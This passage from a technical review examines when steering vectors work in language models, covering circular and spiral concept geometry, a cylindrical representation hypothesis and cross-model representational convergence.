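In the first three cases, the successful edit also pushed activations along a fixed direction, so the failure is not evidence against linear representation. Poupart and colleagues' gridworld is the clearest example, since a mean difference of exactly zero at the fork gives no information about how the policy represents its options. The only good evidence of a different format comes from the smallest recurrent networks, where an edit designed for that format worked and linear edits failed.

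The choice of concept can also make a linear representation look non-linear. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Nanda and colleagues of a transformer trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62% to 75% accurate. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, because the network represents the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. A steering vector from black to white would therefore have failed for about half of the moves.

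*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses a more direct test. It classifies a concept as nonlinearly encoded if a nonlinear probe can find it but the linear measure is low. Mean-difference steering has no effect on these concepts, which the paper explains partly by the separating direction not lining up with the output layer. But a concept could be linearly represented along a direction that the output layer does not use, so the test may label some linear representations as nonlinear.

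Linearity probably varies from concept to concept. Lee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which a linear function could convert a country's activations into its capital's, but not a company's into its chief executive's. The linear relation tended to appear when the two names often occurred together in the training data. This is a correlation, but it would help explain why a method works for one concept and fails for another in the same layer.

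### Circles, spirals and cylinders

Some concepts need more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the months likewise. Let day $k$ lie at

$$p_k=\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

The step from Monday to Tuesday then points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Over a whole week, the steps lead back to the start, so their average is exactly zero:

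$$\frac17\sum_{k=0}^{6}(p_{k+1}-p_k)=0.$$

A mean-difference vector for "one day later" would therefore not exist, even though the model represents the days well. Rotating by about 51 degrees within the plane would move each day to the next.

Lee and colleagues count the circle as a counterexample to linear representation, but Yao and colleagues do not, because the plane containing it is still a linear subspace. Both agree that one direction is not enough. An experimenter can still steer the activation to a particular day, but the vector needed depends on the starting day.

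A spiral combines a circle with steady movement in one direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark found spirals for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and Lei and Cooper found one for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. Suppose a spiral makes one turn every ten numbers, with $n$ at $(n,\cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\sin\frac{2\pi n}{10})$. Adding (10, 0, 0) raises every number by ten, but no single vector raises every number by five, because going from 0 to 5 requires (5, −2, 0) and going from 5 to 10 requires (5, 2, 0). The same representation would therefore appear linear to an experimenter who tried to add ten and curved to one who tried to add five.

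*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smaller departure from linear representation. It keeps one direction per concept but lets the directions overlap, as they must if a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For each prompt, the axis of the cylinder is the difference between the activations with and without the concept. A general steering vector has a part along that axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part helps or hinders steering depending on its angle, and the helpful angles differ from prompt to prompt. This would explain why a vector that works on average fails on many individual inputs.

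Gao and colleagues tested the idea with 100 concepts, mainly on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2 7B. As they had predicted, shrinking the perpendicular part of the steering vector made the concept appear only at greater strengths but kept the text coherent for longer. However, this also shortens the whole vector, and weaker steering would have both effects even without a cylindrical structure. They also found that prompts with similar axes did not respond to steering at similar strengths (correlation −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but so would any account in which the response depends on something other than the axis.

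The detailed maps by Gao and colleagues are more specific evidence. For individual prompts, they trained steering vectors of many lengths and took the first principal component as the axis of a cylinder and the next two as the perpendicular plane. Any three components can define such coordinates, so the cylinder comes from the method. But steering success varied with the angle around the axis, and the good angles stayed nearly the same as the strength increased. This pattern is real, but Gao and colleagues argue that the good angles cannot be reliably predicted from the axis and the steering vector, so no one can yet use the pattern to choose a better vector.

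### The platonic representation hypothesis

The versions discussed so far concern single networks. In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that different networks converge on a shared representation. The hypothesis does not require that representation to be linear.

Two networks may have different widths, so researchers cannot compare their activations number by number. They instead run both networks on the same inputs and compare the relations between those inputs. Nearest-neighbour agreement, for example, finds the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in each network, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and measures how much the two lists overlap:

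$$m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If an average of three of the ten nearest neighbours match, the score is 0.3. With 1,000 inputs, the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Other measures compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

Yao and colleagues object that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies when two representations count as the same. If they count as the same whenever an invertible linear transformation maps one to the other, convergence can become trivial. They cite Kornblith and colleagues' result that a measure this permissive cannot distinguish two networks if both are at least as wide as the number of inputs and their activations are linearly independent. If all distances have to match exactly, networks with different widths and training goals will generally not count as the same. The measures in use fall between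 these extremes, because they ignore rotation and overall scale but not uneven stretching. Whether two networks match also depends on the inputs, since they can represent photographs of animals similarly and diagrams differently.

This makes a high score harder to interpret, but it does not refute the hypothesis. Neighbour agreement also does not measure whether the networks use the shared structure. A linear mapping can provide evidence that they do if, in a properly controlled experiment, it converts one model's steering vector into one that works in another model, because the second model's later layers must respond to the converted direction.

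The successful cases support a narrower claim than Huh and colleagues made. Bello and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same tokenizer and training data, and propose that each keeps a projection of one universal feature space. If $u$ is a point in that space, the source model represents it as $P_S^\top u$ and the target as $P_T^\top u$. A linear mapping from source to target can be exact only if the target keeps nothing that the source has discarded. Moving a vector from a large model to a small one should therefore be easier than the reverse, which fits Chen and colleagues' results for instruction vectors.

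The same experiments suggest that the degree of convergence depends on the concept. The direction for German transferred between the Gemma models far better than the one for Czech, although the mapping may have lost the Czech direction. Directions for emotion transferred between text and images far better than those for left and right. Steering tests one concept at a time, so it can reveal differences that an average similarity score over many inputs would hide.
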